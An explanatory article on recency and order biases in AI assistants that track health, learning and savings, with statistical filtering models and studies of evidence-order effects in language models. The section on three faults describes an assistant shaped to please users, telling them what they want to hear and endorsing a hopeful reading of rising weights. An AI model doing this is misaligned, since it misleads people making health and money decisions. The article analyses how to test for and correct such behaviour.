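# Recency bias in AI feedback on health, learning and finances

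## What recency bias means for an assistant that answers turn by turn

Recency bias is the tendency to give the latest evidence more weight than it deserves. It becomes a problem for AI assistants when people ask about things that change slowly, such as body weight, fitness, mastery of a school subject or savings. The assistant answers one message at a time, and each message tends to bring one new piece of news.

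Suppose a woman has weighed herself every Friday for two months and told an assistant the result. She has gone from 90 kg to 86 kg, about half a kilogram a week. Then she misses a Friday and weighs 87.1 kg the following Monday. She tells the assistant she has gained more than a kilo and asks what to do. The assistant answers that her diet has stopped working and proposes a new one, with fewer carbohydrates and 300 fewer calories a day.

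One weighing cannot support that conclusion. In *Composition of two‐week change in body weight under unrestricted free‐living conditions*, Bhutani, Kahn and colleagues (2017) used a figure of about 9,500 kcal per kilogram of body fat. To gain 1.1 kg of fat in ten days, she would have had to eat roughly 1,000 kcal a day more than she burned. Water is a likelier explanation. Drawing on earlier studies, Bhutani and colleagues put the ordinary swing in body weight over several days to three weeks at 1 to 2 kg. The switch from a Friday to a Monday weighing also explains a little of the gain. Among the 368 adults in *Weekly, Seasonal, and Festive Period Weight Gain Among Australian Adults*, weights averaged 0.18% lower on Fridays than on Mondays, which is about 150 g for her.

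People now commonly talk to assistants about health and money. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 people, in which 34% of US adults say they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, from understanding lab results to deciding whether to see a doctor. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), up from the 230 million it gave in January (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*).

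OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for help with money. Survey figures depend heavily on the question. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which about one in five people who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI. The headline omits that the figure covers only people who had sought advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which around half of American and British adults report using AI tools for financial guidance.

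### What makes a process slow

The true state of a slow process, such as fitness, knowledge or wealth, changes little from day to day but builds up over weeks or years. People can only infer this state from readings, which are single observations such as a weigh-in, a quiz answer, a monthly return or a remark in chat. A state estimate is their best judgment of where the process stands, given all the readings so far.

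In the example the woman cares about her body fat, but the scale cannot distinguish fat from water, food in the gut or muscle. Bhutani and colleagues studied weight changes in 46 adults who were living normally and not trying to change their weight. Over two weeks the average change was only 0.26 kg, but it varied between people with a standard deviation of 1.2 kg. About 84% of each kilogram of change was fat-free mass, largely water. In diet studies that run longer than eight weeks, about three quarters of the lost weight is fat, while after four weeks of dieting the split is nearer to even. The 84% figure may not hold for a dieter, because the participants were not dieting and their body-composition measurements had errors of hundreds of grams, but a kilogram of change on the scale can still be mostly water over two weeks and mostly fat over a few months.

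Other readings are noisy for other reasons. A student can guess a right answer or misread a question she knows how to answer. A pension fund can lose 4% in a month when its owner saved as planned.

Effects also arrive late. *Impact of Fiscal Policy for Sugar-Sweetened Beverages*, a simulation of a drinks tax in Brazil, uses a widely used model of body weight published by Hall and colleagues in 2011. In that model, a lasting cut of 100 kJ a day (about 24 kcal) eventually lowers body weight by one kilogram. About half of the loss comes in the first year, and it takes about three years to reach 95%. The model assumes that physical activity stays the same, which real dieters may not manage. Still, the first few weighings after a small change of diet provide very little information about whether the change works. An assistant that revises the plan after each disappointing reading also makes the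 plan harder to judge, because no version stays in place long enough to have its effect.

The woman's 87.1 kg reading is still evidence, and it should move the estimate somewhat. Anyone who knows how noisy the readings are and how fast her underlying weight changes can calculate by how much.

### What the assistant has in front of it

Today's assistants are built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text. Apart from what it learned in training, the model works only from its context window, the text it can take into account when it produces a reply. That text normally includes the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and instructions from both the user and the company that runs the assistant. It may also include material from assistant memory, which is information the system stores from earlier sessions and adds to the context window later.

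According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. The system searches for older material when it seems likely to improve the answer, rather than for every response, and it does not keep every detail of every conversation.

For the woman with the scale, much depends on where her eight weeks of readings are. If she has kept one long conversation going, they are all in the earlier turns. If she opened a new chat each Friday, the model gets them only through memory, perhaps as a summary such as "is trying to lose weight". If they are in Apple Health, which ChatGPT users in the United States can connect, OpenAI says the assistant asks for permission by default before using them. A reply may therefore ignore two months of progress because the model never received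 the readings. This gap in the data can produce the same bad advice as a bias, so anyone investigating the advice has to rule it out first by checking what the context window held.

Access to the history can change the reply substantially. OpenAI published two sample answers to a user who wants to save a little more over the next few months. In one, the assistant has no account data, and its suggestions include tracking one number, the weekly increase in savings. For someone paid monthly, most of those readings would be nearly worthless. In the other, the assistant has the user's accounts and notes that May has only just begun. It sensibly gives the incomplete month less weight and bases its plan mostly on February to April. OpenAI chose both samples for a product announcement, so they illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it is.

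### Three faults that share a name

If the model did have all the readings and still proposed a new diet, at least three things could have gone wrong, and people may call any of them recency bias.

One possibility is that the model has misjudged the woman's weight trend. It has taken 87.1 kg as her true weight and concluded that the trend has reversed, relying on the last reading more than the process behind the readings justifies. A person with a notebook can make the same mistake.

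Another is a wrong use of text. The 87.1 kg may have counted for too much because it stood near the end of the context window, regardless of its date. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), a study of the early language model GPT-3, uses "recency bias" in this sense, defining it as a tendency to repeat answers that appear towards the end of the prompt. The prompts contained a few worked examples for the model to imitate, and the last example was no newer than the first in any sense that mattered to the task.

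Recency bias is one of several position biases in language models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), which deals with the type of neural network behind most language models, distinguishes it from primacy bias, where the earliest text has too much influence, and from the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, where models make poor use of material in the centre of a long context. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the dominant effect varies with the model, the length of the text and the task. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) describes a shift towards the end of the text as the context window fills up. A very long coaching conversation might therefore go wrong in a different way from a short one.

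In the literature on search engines, recency bias can also mean a preference for documents with newer publication dates, which is how Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*. They put artificial dates in front of passages and asked models to rank them, so that the date could vary while the passage stayed the same. A publication date is different from a position in the text or a reading of a slow process, and a finding about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

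The remaining possibility is a wrong objective. The model may hold a perfectly good estimate and still recommend a new diet, because the user is upset, she has asked what to do, and a new plan feels like help. In this case the reply is shaped to please now. Choukhmane and colleagues raise a worry of this kind about financial advice. General-purpose language models, they point out, are not optimized to improve household decisions, and in pursuit of engagement they might confirm people's biases or tell them what they want to hear. (Their own conclusion about current models is more favourable than that.)

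User satisfaction is a poor guide here. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% call it somewhat helpful. Those answers reflect how helpful the information seemed to users, who may not learn for months whether it did them any good. A company that trains a model on ratings people give right after a reply has the same problem.

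A model with the wrong objective does not always overreact, that is, move an estimate or forecast further than the evidence warrants. Suppose the woman had written that she was sure her weight gain was only water and hoped she could carry on as before. A model whose objective was to please her would agree, and it would still agree after six weeks of rising weights, when it should not.

### Why each fault needs its own test and remedy

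In an everyday conversation, the newest reading is also the last thing in the text and the one the user has feelings about. If the assistant gives that reading too much weight, a tester can't tell from a single reply whether the date, the position or the user's mood was responsible, and has to vary each one separately to find out.

To test the estimate, the tester can keep the layout and wording fixed, vary the size of the newest reading, and compare how far the model's estimate moves with how far it should move. To test the use of text, the tester can date every reading and then shuffle the order in which the readings appear. The dates preserve all the information, so if the answer changes, position is affecting it when it should not. Without dates, this test fails because the order is evidence of which reading came last. To test the objective, the tester can keep the readings and their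 order fixed and change the hopes the user expresses. It also helps to ask the model separately where the weight stands and what the user should do. If the model estimates the trend correctly but gives advice that contradicts its estimate, the problem is not its arithmetic.

The remedies also differ. A developer can correct a wrong estimate by computing the trend outside the model with ordinary statistics and supplying the result. If the model uses the text wrongly, the developer can change how the system arranges the history, for instance by replacing remarks scattered over forty turns with a compact dated table. Neither measure does much about a wrong objective, because if a model leans towards pleasing the user, its replies can still contradict an accurate trend line in a well-ordered table. Correcting the objective requires a different standard of success in training and evaluation. When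 faults occur together, repairing one may improve the replies only a little, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the repair was useless.

### When the latest evidence should count most

Favouring recent evidence is often right. If a runner reports that she tore a calf muscle yesterday, her training plan is out of date, however many good weeks preceded the injury. If a man loses his job, a budget built on his old salary is wrong from that day. Unlike the high weighing, these messages report a change in the person's situation, and they contain little noise, since people are seldom mistaken about whether they still have a job. OpenAI promotes its health feature with a case like the runner's, in which the assistant considers a recent injury when suggesting weekend activities.

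The opposite error is ignoring new evidence. OpenAI warns that connected records may still list a medication after the patient has stopped taking it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which explains how the company redesigned ChatGPT's memory, describes a user who asks for dinner suggestions during a trip to Singapore and later, back home, finds that the assistant still places him there. The redesign aims to revise such entries as time passes. This is correct for a person's location, because the new fact replaces the old one. A new weighing, however, adds to the previous eight, and a memory that kept only the newest number would lose most of what is known about the trend.

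Some old facts stay relevant for years. At the launch of ChatGPT's health feature, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of applications, told reporters that a doctor had prescribed her a standard antibiotic during a hospital stay. According to Goldman, ChatGPT had her medical history and flagged that the drug could reactivate a serious infection from years before. This is an executive's anecdote from a product launch, but it shows why an assistant shouldn't decide what matters by age alone. An instruction such as "do not react to a single message" would improve the advice about the weigh-in but do harm in the case of the torn muscle. The assistant has to judge whether a message reports a noisy reading of a state that has probably hardly moved, or a change in the state itself.

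## How much weight the latest reading deserves

When a quantity changes in small steps and its readings are noisy, statistical methods can determine how far an estimate should move toward the latest reading. This distance, as a share of the gap between the old estimate and the latest reading, is called the gain, and it is the standard for judging an assistant. An assistant gives the latest reading too much weight if it moves its estimate by a much larger share, and too little if it moves it by a much smaller one.

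### The local level model

The simplest model of a slow process is the local level model. Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, a set of lecture notes, defines it with two equations. In words:

state tomorrow = state today + random step

reading today = state today + noise

Steps and noise average zero, follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are independent of each other. Q is the variance of the steps and R the variance of the noise. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of a deviation.) An observer sees only the readings, and updates the estimate after each one:

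new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K is the gain. Its size depends on how uncertain the old estimate is compared with the reading. If P is the variance of the old estimate's error just before the reading, then K = P / (P + R). After the reading the error variance falls to K × R, and by the next day it has grown by Q because the state has taken another step. This procedure is the Kalman filter. After enough readings the daily growth and the daily reduction balance, so P = K × R + Q. With r = Q/R, this gives K² = r(1 − K), and the positive solution is the long-run gain:

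K = (−r + √(r² + 4r)) / 2

K depends only on r, the ratio of the two variances. When r is small, as it is for slow processes, K is close to the typical step divided by the typical noise.

The update rule is the same as exponential smoothing. The latest reading has weight K, the one before it K(1 − K), the one before that K(1 − K)², and so on. Each new reading multiplies the weights of all the earlier ones by 1 − K, so they shrink but never reach zero.

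The economist Milton Friedman used this scheme in 1956 to describe how people forecast their income, justifying it informally as plausible. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* recounts how John Muth worked backwards in 1960 to find a process for which the scheme is optimal, a random walk plus noise, which is the local level model. McCulloch (2005), in *The Kalman Foundations of Adaptive Least Squares, With Application to U.S. Inflation*, stresses that the behaviour of the process therefore determines the gain, rather than the forecaster's taste. McCulloch criticizes economists who simply picked a value, and estimates one from data instead. For a model that forecasts monthly US inflation, the long-run gain was 0.0078, which amounts to relying on about the last 128 months.

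### A weighing worked through

Suppose a man weighs himself every day, the noise in his readings has a standard deviation of 0.8 kg, and his true weight moves up or down by 0.1 kg a day. Then r = 0.01/0.64 ≈ 0.016 and K ≈ 0.12. If the scale shows 1.6 kg more than his estimate, the estimate should rise by about 0.19 kg.

The last seven weighings make up 58% of the weight in his estimate, and the last 28 make up 97%. The estimate's typical error is 0.27 kg, about a third of the error of a single weighing. A reading at least 1.6 kg above the estimate is less unusual than it feels, since in this model it occurs on about 3% of days, or 11 times a year, when nothing is wrong.

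The gain is higher when the record is short. With no earlier information, the gain is 1 for the first reading, 0.50 for the second, 0.34 for the third and still 0.17 on the seventh day. An assistant may therefore be right to rely heavily on a new user's latest readings.

The gain is also higher when readings are further apart, since the state has had longer to change. With the same numbers, it is 0.28 for weekly weighings and about 0.30 for the woman who weighed herself after a ten-day gap. Losing half a kilogram a week from her last Friday weight of 86 kg, she would have been near 85.3 kg by that Monday, but the scale showed 87.1 kg. Adding 30% of the difference to 85.3 kg gives an estimate of about 85.8 kg, slightly below her Friday weight.

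### Finding the two variances

In this model, the difference between two readings taken 14 days apart has a variance of 2R + 14Q. The illustrative numbers give a standard deviation of 1.19 kg, close to the 1.2 kg that Bhutani and colleagues measured. This match only weakly supports those numbers, because many combinations of Q and R produce the same variance.

Smart-scale data suggest less noise. Turicchi, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2020), in *Data Imputation and Body Weight Variability Calculation Using Linear and Nonlinear Methods*, hid some of the weighings of 50 people and tried to reconstruct them. The best methods were off by about 0.63% of body weight, or 0.5 kg for the average participant. That error includes the noise in the hidden weighing, so the noise in this group was probably no more than 0.5 kg. If the noise is 0.5 kg and the two-week spread is 1.2 kg, the daily steps must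 be about 0.26 kg, and the gain rises to 0.40.

The right gain within this range depends partly on what the person wants to know. Extra water can stay in the body for days. This is a real change in total weight, but someone who cares about body fat should treat it as noise and use a lower gain. In *The Hacker's Diet*, John Walker recommends exponential smoothing for daily weighings and uses a gain of 0.1.

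A developer with a long record can estimate both variances from the day-to-day changes. A noisy high reading produces a rise followed by a fall, whereas a true step produces a rise that lasts. In Koopman's equations, the covariance between one day's change and the next is −R, and the variance of the daily changes is Q + 2R. For a slow process, Q is a small difference between two large numbers, so a few weeks of data give a poor estimate of it.

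### How long a trend takes to appear

A loss of 0.5 kg a week is 0.07 kg a day, far below the noise. To check whether the loss is real, one can fit a straight line to the readings and divide its slope by the slope's standard error, the typical error in a fitted slope. Researchers commonly want a ratio of at least 2. The table shows the expected ratio for a true loss of 0.5 kg a week and noise of 0.8 kg.

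| Daily weighings | Noise only | Noise plus random daily steps of 0.1 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 21 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 28 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

After one week, a diet that works looks almost the same as one that does nothing. After four weeks the trend is fairly clear, though less so if the person's true weight also drifts for reasons unrelated to the diet.

A single new reading also changes the trend less when the record is longer. If the woman's eight Friday weighings fell evenly from 90 to 86 kg, the fitted loss is 0.57 kg a week. Adding the high Monday reading reduces it to 0.44 kg a week. This suggests that she is losing weight a little more slowly than she believed, but it isn't a good reason to think she has begun to gain.

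A plain local level model lags behind a steady trend because it predicts no change from one day to the next. Koopman's notes extend it with a slope that can change slowly. An assistant that tracks someone's diet or savings plan needs the version with a slope, or at least a fitted line.

### Regression to the mean

When a reading is 1.6 kg above the estimate, the daily weigher should expect the next one to be only 0.19 kg above it, so the scale will probably show about 1.4 kg less the next day even if he changes nothing. This is regression to the mean. An extreme reading is usually extreme partly because of noise, and the next reading's noise is unlikely to be as large in the same direction. Unusually low readings tend to be followed by higher ones for the same reason.

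The effect can be large for blood pressure. *The case for home monitoring in hypertension* describes 85 people whom trained staff measured twice, two weeks apart, with no change in treatment. The two averages were similar, but individual readings differed by as much as 30 mmHg. *How Should We Measure and Deal with Office Blood Pressure in 2021?* reports that even within one session, only 45% of first systolic readings came within 5 mmHg of the average of the next three, and a quarter were more than 10 mmHg away.

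People who act on an extreme reading therefore tend to see an improvement afterwards, and may credit the action for it. The diet that the assistant proposed to the woman would also have seemed to work before it had removed much fat, because it reduced carbohydrates. The body stores carbohydrate as glycogen, which Bhutani and colleagues note is bound to three or four times its weight in water, and eating fewer carbohydrates can release some of that water within days.

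### When the state itself returns to a level

Because of noise, an unusually high or low reading tends to be followed by one closer to the average, even if the true state doesn't change. The true state may also return to a long-run level over time. In the usual model, its distance from that level is ρ times its previous distance, plus a new random disturbance.

At ρ = 0 the last value doesn't help predict the next, so the best forecast is the long-run level. At ρ = 1 the process is a random walk, and the best forecast is the last value alone. At ρ = 0.5, half of today's deviation from the long-run level is expected to remain after one period and a quarter after two. A stock fund's monthly returns have a ρ near 0, while the account's balance has a ρ near 1. Experimenters like this process because they can set ρ and so know the correct forecast.

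These forecasts assume the value is measured without noise. When it isn't, the forecaster has to use the gain to estimate the current state, then multiply that estimate's distance from the long-run level by ρ.

Body weight probably has a ρ slightly below 1. *The Rise and Fall of Physiological Theories* describes how weight can stay fairly stable without any control over appetite, even if food intake and energy use vary at random, because heavier bodies burn more energy. If a deviation halves in about a year, as in the weight model behind the Brazilian drinks-tax study, ρ is about 0.998 a day. Over a few weeks this is hard to tell from a random walk, but over several years the difference is large.

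### When recent evidence should dominate

A gain near 1 is right when the state moves a lot between readings and the readings are accurate, as with influenza. Google Flu Trends estimated the share of US doctor visits related to flu from people's web searches, using 45 search variables at first and later about 160. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a rule that repeats the latest official weekly figure. From 2007 to 2015, the rule had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google. Official figures are later revised, which could have favoured the rule, but with the figures first published its error was still lower, at 0.27 against 0.42. Repeating the figure from a year earlier gave an error of 0.73.

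Katsikopoulos and colleagues see this as a success for simple rules. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, doubts that simplicity explains the success and asks whether adaptability does. Adaptability matters more for choosing a gain. Using the year-old figure is just as simple, but it failed because flu seasons differ.

Better measurement also raises the gain. *Establishing energy requirements for body weight maintenance* reports that the weight of six people in a controlled study varied by only 0.29 kg over ten days. With noise that low and the same daily steps of 0.1 kg, the gain is 0.29 instead of 0.12. A reading 1.6 kg above the estimate would then more likely reflect a real change or a faulty scale than noise.

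If a person's true weight changes suddenly, a filter with a gain of 0.12 needs between five and six days to close half the gap and 18 days to close 90% of it. The assistant can avoid this delay by using what the user says in chat. Suppose a user says he has just spent two weeks in hospital, which could easily have shifted his true weight by 2 kg in either direction. The developer can add that uncertainty to P once. The gain then rises to 0.86 for the next weighing, drops to 0.47 and 0.33 for the two after that, and continues falling towards 0.12, so the assistant gives new readings extra weight for only a few days.

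### Why an alarm needs another rule

A state estimate should be close to the truth on average. Deciding when to sound an alarm means weighing the harm of a missed danger against the harm of a false alarm, so it can be right to sound one even when the danger is improbable. If missing an emergency is a hundred times as bad as making an unnecessary phone call, the patient should call once the probability of an emergency reaches about 1%.

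Patients with heart failure weigh themselves daily because rising weight can mean that fluid is building up. Changes in water weight are noise to a dieter but are what these patients are watching for. European guidelines recommend alerting a professional after a gain of 2 kg in three days. *Perceived symptoms as the primary indicators for 30-day heart failure readmission* gives the American Heart Association's threshold as 2 to 3 pounds in a day or 5 pounds in a week, and notes that the advice rests mainly on expert consensus.

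Cuba Gyllensten, Bonomi and colleagues (2016), in *Early Indication of Decompensated Heart Failure in Patients on Home-Telemonitoring*, tested weight-gain rules on 91 patients. The European rule gave warning in the two weeks before only 13% of hospital admissions. A rule of more than 2 pounds in a day caught 67%, but it also raised an alarm in 44% of the two-week periods that did not end in an admission. Only 1.4% of its alarms were correct. Such a rule can still be worth using if the calls it prompts prevent admissions and preventing one admission justifies about 70 unnecessary calls.

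Trends can improve alarms too. *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring* explains a method that compares two exponentially weighted averages, one with a short memory and one with a long memory, and sounds an alarm when the short one rises far enough above the other. In the test by Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, it caught 33% of admissions, with false alarms in 9% of the other periods. Only 15 admissions had enough weighings to count, so its advantage over the European rule is at most three patients' admissions. Measuring fluid in the chest with an electrical vest worked better than any rule based on weight.

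An assistant may therefore need to respond to the same reading in two ways. For example, it can tell a heart patient that a gain of 1.6 kg hardly changes the estimate of his body fat, and also tell him to call his clinic.

### Do real lives follow such models?

One way real readings violate the model's assumptions is that their noise follows a weekly cycle. *Weekly, Seasonal, and Festive Period Weight Gain Among Australian Adults* found that weight varied by about 0.3% over the week, and *Weekly, seasonal and holiday body weight fluctuation patterns* found a variation of about 0.35% in a European trial. A developer can add a day-of-week term to the model or compare each reading with earlier ones from the same weekday.

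Water retention that lasts several days is harder to handle, because consecutive readings then share the same error. If half of each day's noise carried over to the next, the ratio of 3.8 after 28 weighings would fall to a little over 2. Some readings are also wrong. Turicchi and colleagues list clothed weighings, typing errors and another person of similar weight using the scale as causes, and they removed physically implausible values before the analysis. They also note that a break in self-weighing may be a sign of weight gain. The woman's missed Friday might therefore be weak evidence of a gain, and the local level model ignores it.

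Even so, two simple smoothing methods, Kalman smoothing and an exponentially weighted average, filled the gaps in their real data best, ahead of two machine-learning methods. Drawing a straight line between neighbouring weighings was nearly as good. This only partly supports the model. Filling a gap is easier than forecasting because the later readings are available, and the 50 participants were the most diligent weighers among 1,627.

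A rough gain is also good enough for most purposes. With the illustrative numbers, the best gain gives a typical error of 0.27 kg. Halving or doubling it raises the error to only 0.31 or 0.32 kg, while believing every reading fully raises it to 0.8 kg. Plausible gains for daily weighings run from about 0.1 to 0.4, so a tester shouldn't fault an assistant for moving its estimate by 0.4 kg after a reading 1.6 kg too high. A move of 1.5 kg is too large for any gain in that range, and is unjustified if the user has reported no event that could explain the jump.

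## Testing whether order and timing change a model's judgment

Testing whether order or timing changes a model's judgment is simpler than working out the right gain, because it doesn't require knowing how noisy the readings are or how fast the state moves. The tester gives the model the same evidence twice, changes only its order or when the question is asked, and checks whether the judgment changes. If the order carries no information, a consistent shift is an error, even when nobody knows the correct judgment. The test can't show how large an estimate should be, because that requires a process with a known answer.

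Most experiments of this kind test judgments about a fixed fact, such as whether a defendant committed a crime, which doesn't depend on the order in which a court hears two witnesses. In a slow process, the order in which readings were taken matters, so each one needs a date before a tester shuffles them.

### How step-by-step judgment favours the last item

Psychologists studied order effects long before language models existed. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) describes a person who holds a belief, meets a piece of evidence and adjusts the belief:

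new belief = old belief + w × (strength of the evidence − reference point)

When people estimate a quantity, the reference point is the old belief, and the equation has the same form as the Kalman update, with w as the gain. When people judge whether a claim is true, the reference point is zero, and evidence against the claim has a negative strength. Here w depends on the old belief, which lies between 0 and 1. If the evidence counts against the claim, w is proportional to the old belief, and if the evidence supports the claim, w is proportional to 1 minus the old belief. Equally strong opposing evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, while supporting evidence raises a weak belief more.

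Suppose a juror's belief in the defendant's guilt starts at 0.5, and she hears an incriminating item of strength +0.6 and an exonerating item of strength −0.6, with both constants of proportionality set to 1. If the incriminating item comes first, her belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.80, then falls by 0.80 × 0.6 to 0.32. If the exonerating item comes first, her belief falls by 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.20, then rises by 0.80 × 0.6 to 0.68. In both cases, she ends up favoring the side supported by the last item. With these constants, the gap between the two final beliefs is the product of the two strengths' magnitudes, here 0.36, whatever her starting belief.

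Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities, produces no such gap. An item that raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by four. An equally strong item on the other side divides them by four, so the juror ends at 0.5 in either order.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy rather than recency when people judge only once, at the end of a short, simple task, because the first item sets the starting point and people adjust once for all the rest. In complex tasks they expected recency whether people judge once or after each item, because people save effort by working through the items one at a time.

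*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) tested whether the order of evidence changes people's judgment, using a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. When people gave a judgment after every piece, their final estimate of the probability of guilt averaged 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defence did. People who judged only after each block of four showed no reliable order effect, even though the task was complex. In a second study, 93 people judged the first block piece by piece and the second as a whole. The gap was about five percentage points, which could easily be chance. Recency in people may therefore depend on judging the later evidence piece by piece.

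A chat resembles the step-by-step condition. The woman who reports her weight every Friday gets an assessment each time, and each assessment is still in the conversation when she sends her next reading. But unlike a juror, who may remember her last opinion better than the evidence behind it, a language model processes the whole available transcript again for each reply, so it could in principle weigh all the readings afresh.

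### Order and timing in criminal cases

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models with people. The researchers simplified six real Polish criminal cases and divided the evidence in each into an incriminating part and an exonerating part. The models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, either only after reading both parts or after each part. Each model completed 720 trials. The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with 120 participants, including judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys.

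| Who judged, and how often | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, once | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, twice | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, once | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, twice | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, once | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, twice | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and both models gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating part came last, and the gap between the two orders widened when they also gave a rating halfway through. For GPT-4o, the halfway rating raised the final rating in both orders, which didn't happen with people. GPT-5.2's ratings varied much less. A slightly different mix of cases in the two groups could explain its gap of 0.23, but its order effect over all trials is clear when the analysis controls for which case was rated.

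Changing the instructions did little to reduce the order effect. Bessis and colleagues told the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating. For GPT-4o, only the request for careful reasoning reliably reduced the order effect, by about 0.3 points out of 1.5. The models had to answer with a number alone, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that write out their reasoning first. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) also found that instructions had little effect, in a test where a picture and a text disagreed. Telling the models to trust the picture left the order effect at 89% to 145% of its original size.

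In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026) compared questions asked while the evidence was still arriving with questions asked only at the end. Many models diverged from people, and newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors. Both results seem to conflict with the criminal cases, in which a halfway question increased recency bias in both people and models, and the newer model was steadier. Bessis and colleagues tested only two models from one company on one kind of task, so the improvement between generations may not hold for other models or tasks. Until someone explains the conflict, developers shouldn't assume that waiting for all the evidence before judging, which seems to help people, will also help a model.

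### One piece of evidence in four positions

Swapping two blocks of evidence can show that order matters, but not whether the last position adds weight or the first position loses it. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, addressed this by moving a single result. They gave models ten experimental results about a biological hypothesis and asked for the probability that it was true. They placed one strongly supportive result first, fourth, seventh or tenth, and kept the other nine, which were neutral, in a fixed order. They repeated this for 256 hypotheses in each of three fields.

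They then took the belief when the strong result came first and subtracted the average belief for the three later places. A positive difference means primacy. The difference is measured in decibans, a logarithmic unit of odds. An increase of one deciban raises a belief from 50% to about 56%.

| Model | First place minus later places (decibans) |
|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 |
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.69 |
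| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 |

Ibis0 is a version of the open model Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained to give accurate probabilities. The position effect for GPT-5.6 Sol is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 5 leans towards later evidence, but the effect would move a 50% belief by less than two percentage points. The classifier makes the most accurate forecasts but also has the largest position effect, so accuracy doesn't guarantee that order is harmless.

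Written reasoning shifted weight towards later positions by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. This reduced primacy in Qwen3 and turned slight primacy into slight recency in Ibis0. The estimate for Qwen3 is imprecise, so the evidence comes mainly from Ibis0. A developer who turns reasoning on to reduce primacy should check that it hasn't introduced recency.

The size and direction of order effects also depend on the task and the wording, so a result for one model and one prompt is a poor guide to another. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found consistent primacy in Google's Gemma 4, but its strength varied about fivefold with how the prompt presented the material. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, swapping a correct text and a conflicting one changed the results by −11 to +56 percentage points across six combinations of model and test set.

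### When earlier answers accumulate

As a chat grows, it contains more of the model's own replies. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect later ones, using 12 models and about 84,000 queries. The models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed.

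Earlier turns changed the majority verdict in 15% of the comparisons. The effect was more than twice as strong on questions the model answered inconsistently in fresh conversations as on questions it always answered the same way. Five earlier turns had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit tested two small models with five one-sided turns placed at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn conversation. The position made no detectable difference, so this effect of accumulated verdicts is separate from recency. It also isn't agreement with the user, because the prompts contained no user opinions. Fifty turns of plain factual questions had much less effect, so the earlier verdicts seem to matter more than the length of the conversation.

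Temkit interprets the shift as a pull towards the earlier answers, but the data don't establish its direction. After mostly "no" answers, the average score was negative, which under the paper's scoring rule means that "no" became less common. In a separate measurement on two small models, "yes" was also more likely after a run of "no" answers than in a fresh conversation. The experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts can change the next one, but weak evidence that they make it agree with them.

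A language model's beliefs can also depend on the order in which it receives evidence. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave language models observations of an unknown function one at a time and tracked their predictions. The models' final predictions could differ when the same observations came in a different order, which does not happen with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task.

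Temkit's main remedy is a fresh conversation for every item. An assistant that tracks someone's weight can't discard the history, but a developer can start a fresh context that includes the dated readings and omits the old assessments, so that earlier verdicts don't influence the new one. This doesn't help when outdated facts return from the assistant's memory, because the content itself is wrong.

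### Labels that say "new"

A model that ranks or judges texts may also prefer one because it carries a recent date or a label such as "new". Fang and colleagues found that models ranked passages higher when they were given newer artificial dates. A date or label stays with its text when the order changes, so a newly dated passage can gain an advantage even when it comes first. Testers can reveal this preference by swapping the dates or labels between texts, but not by changing the order alone.

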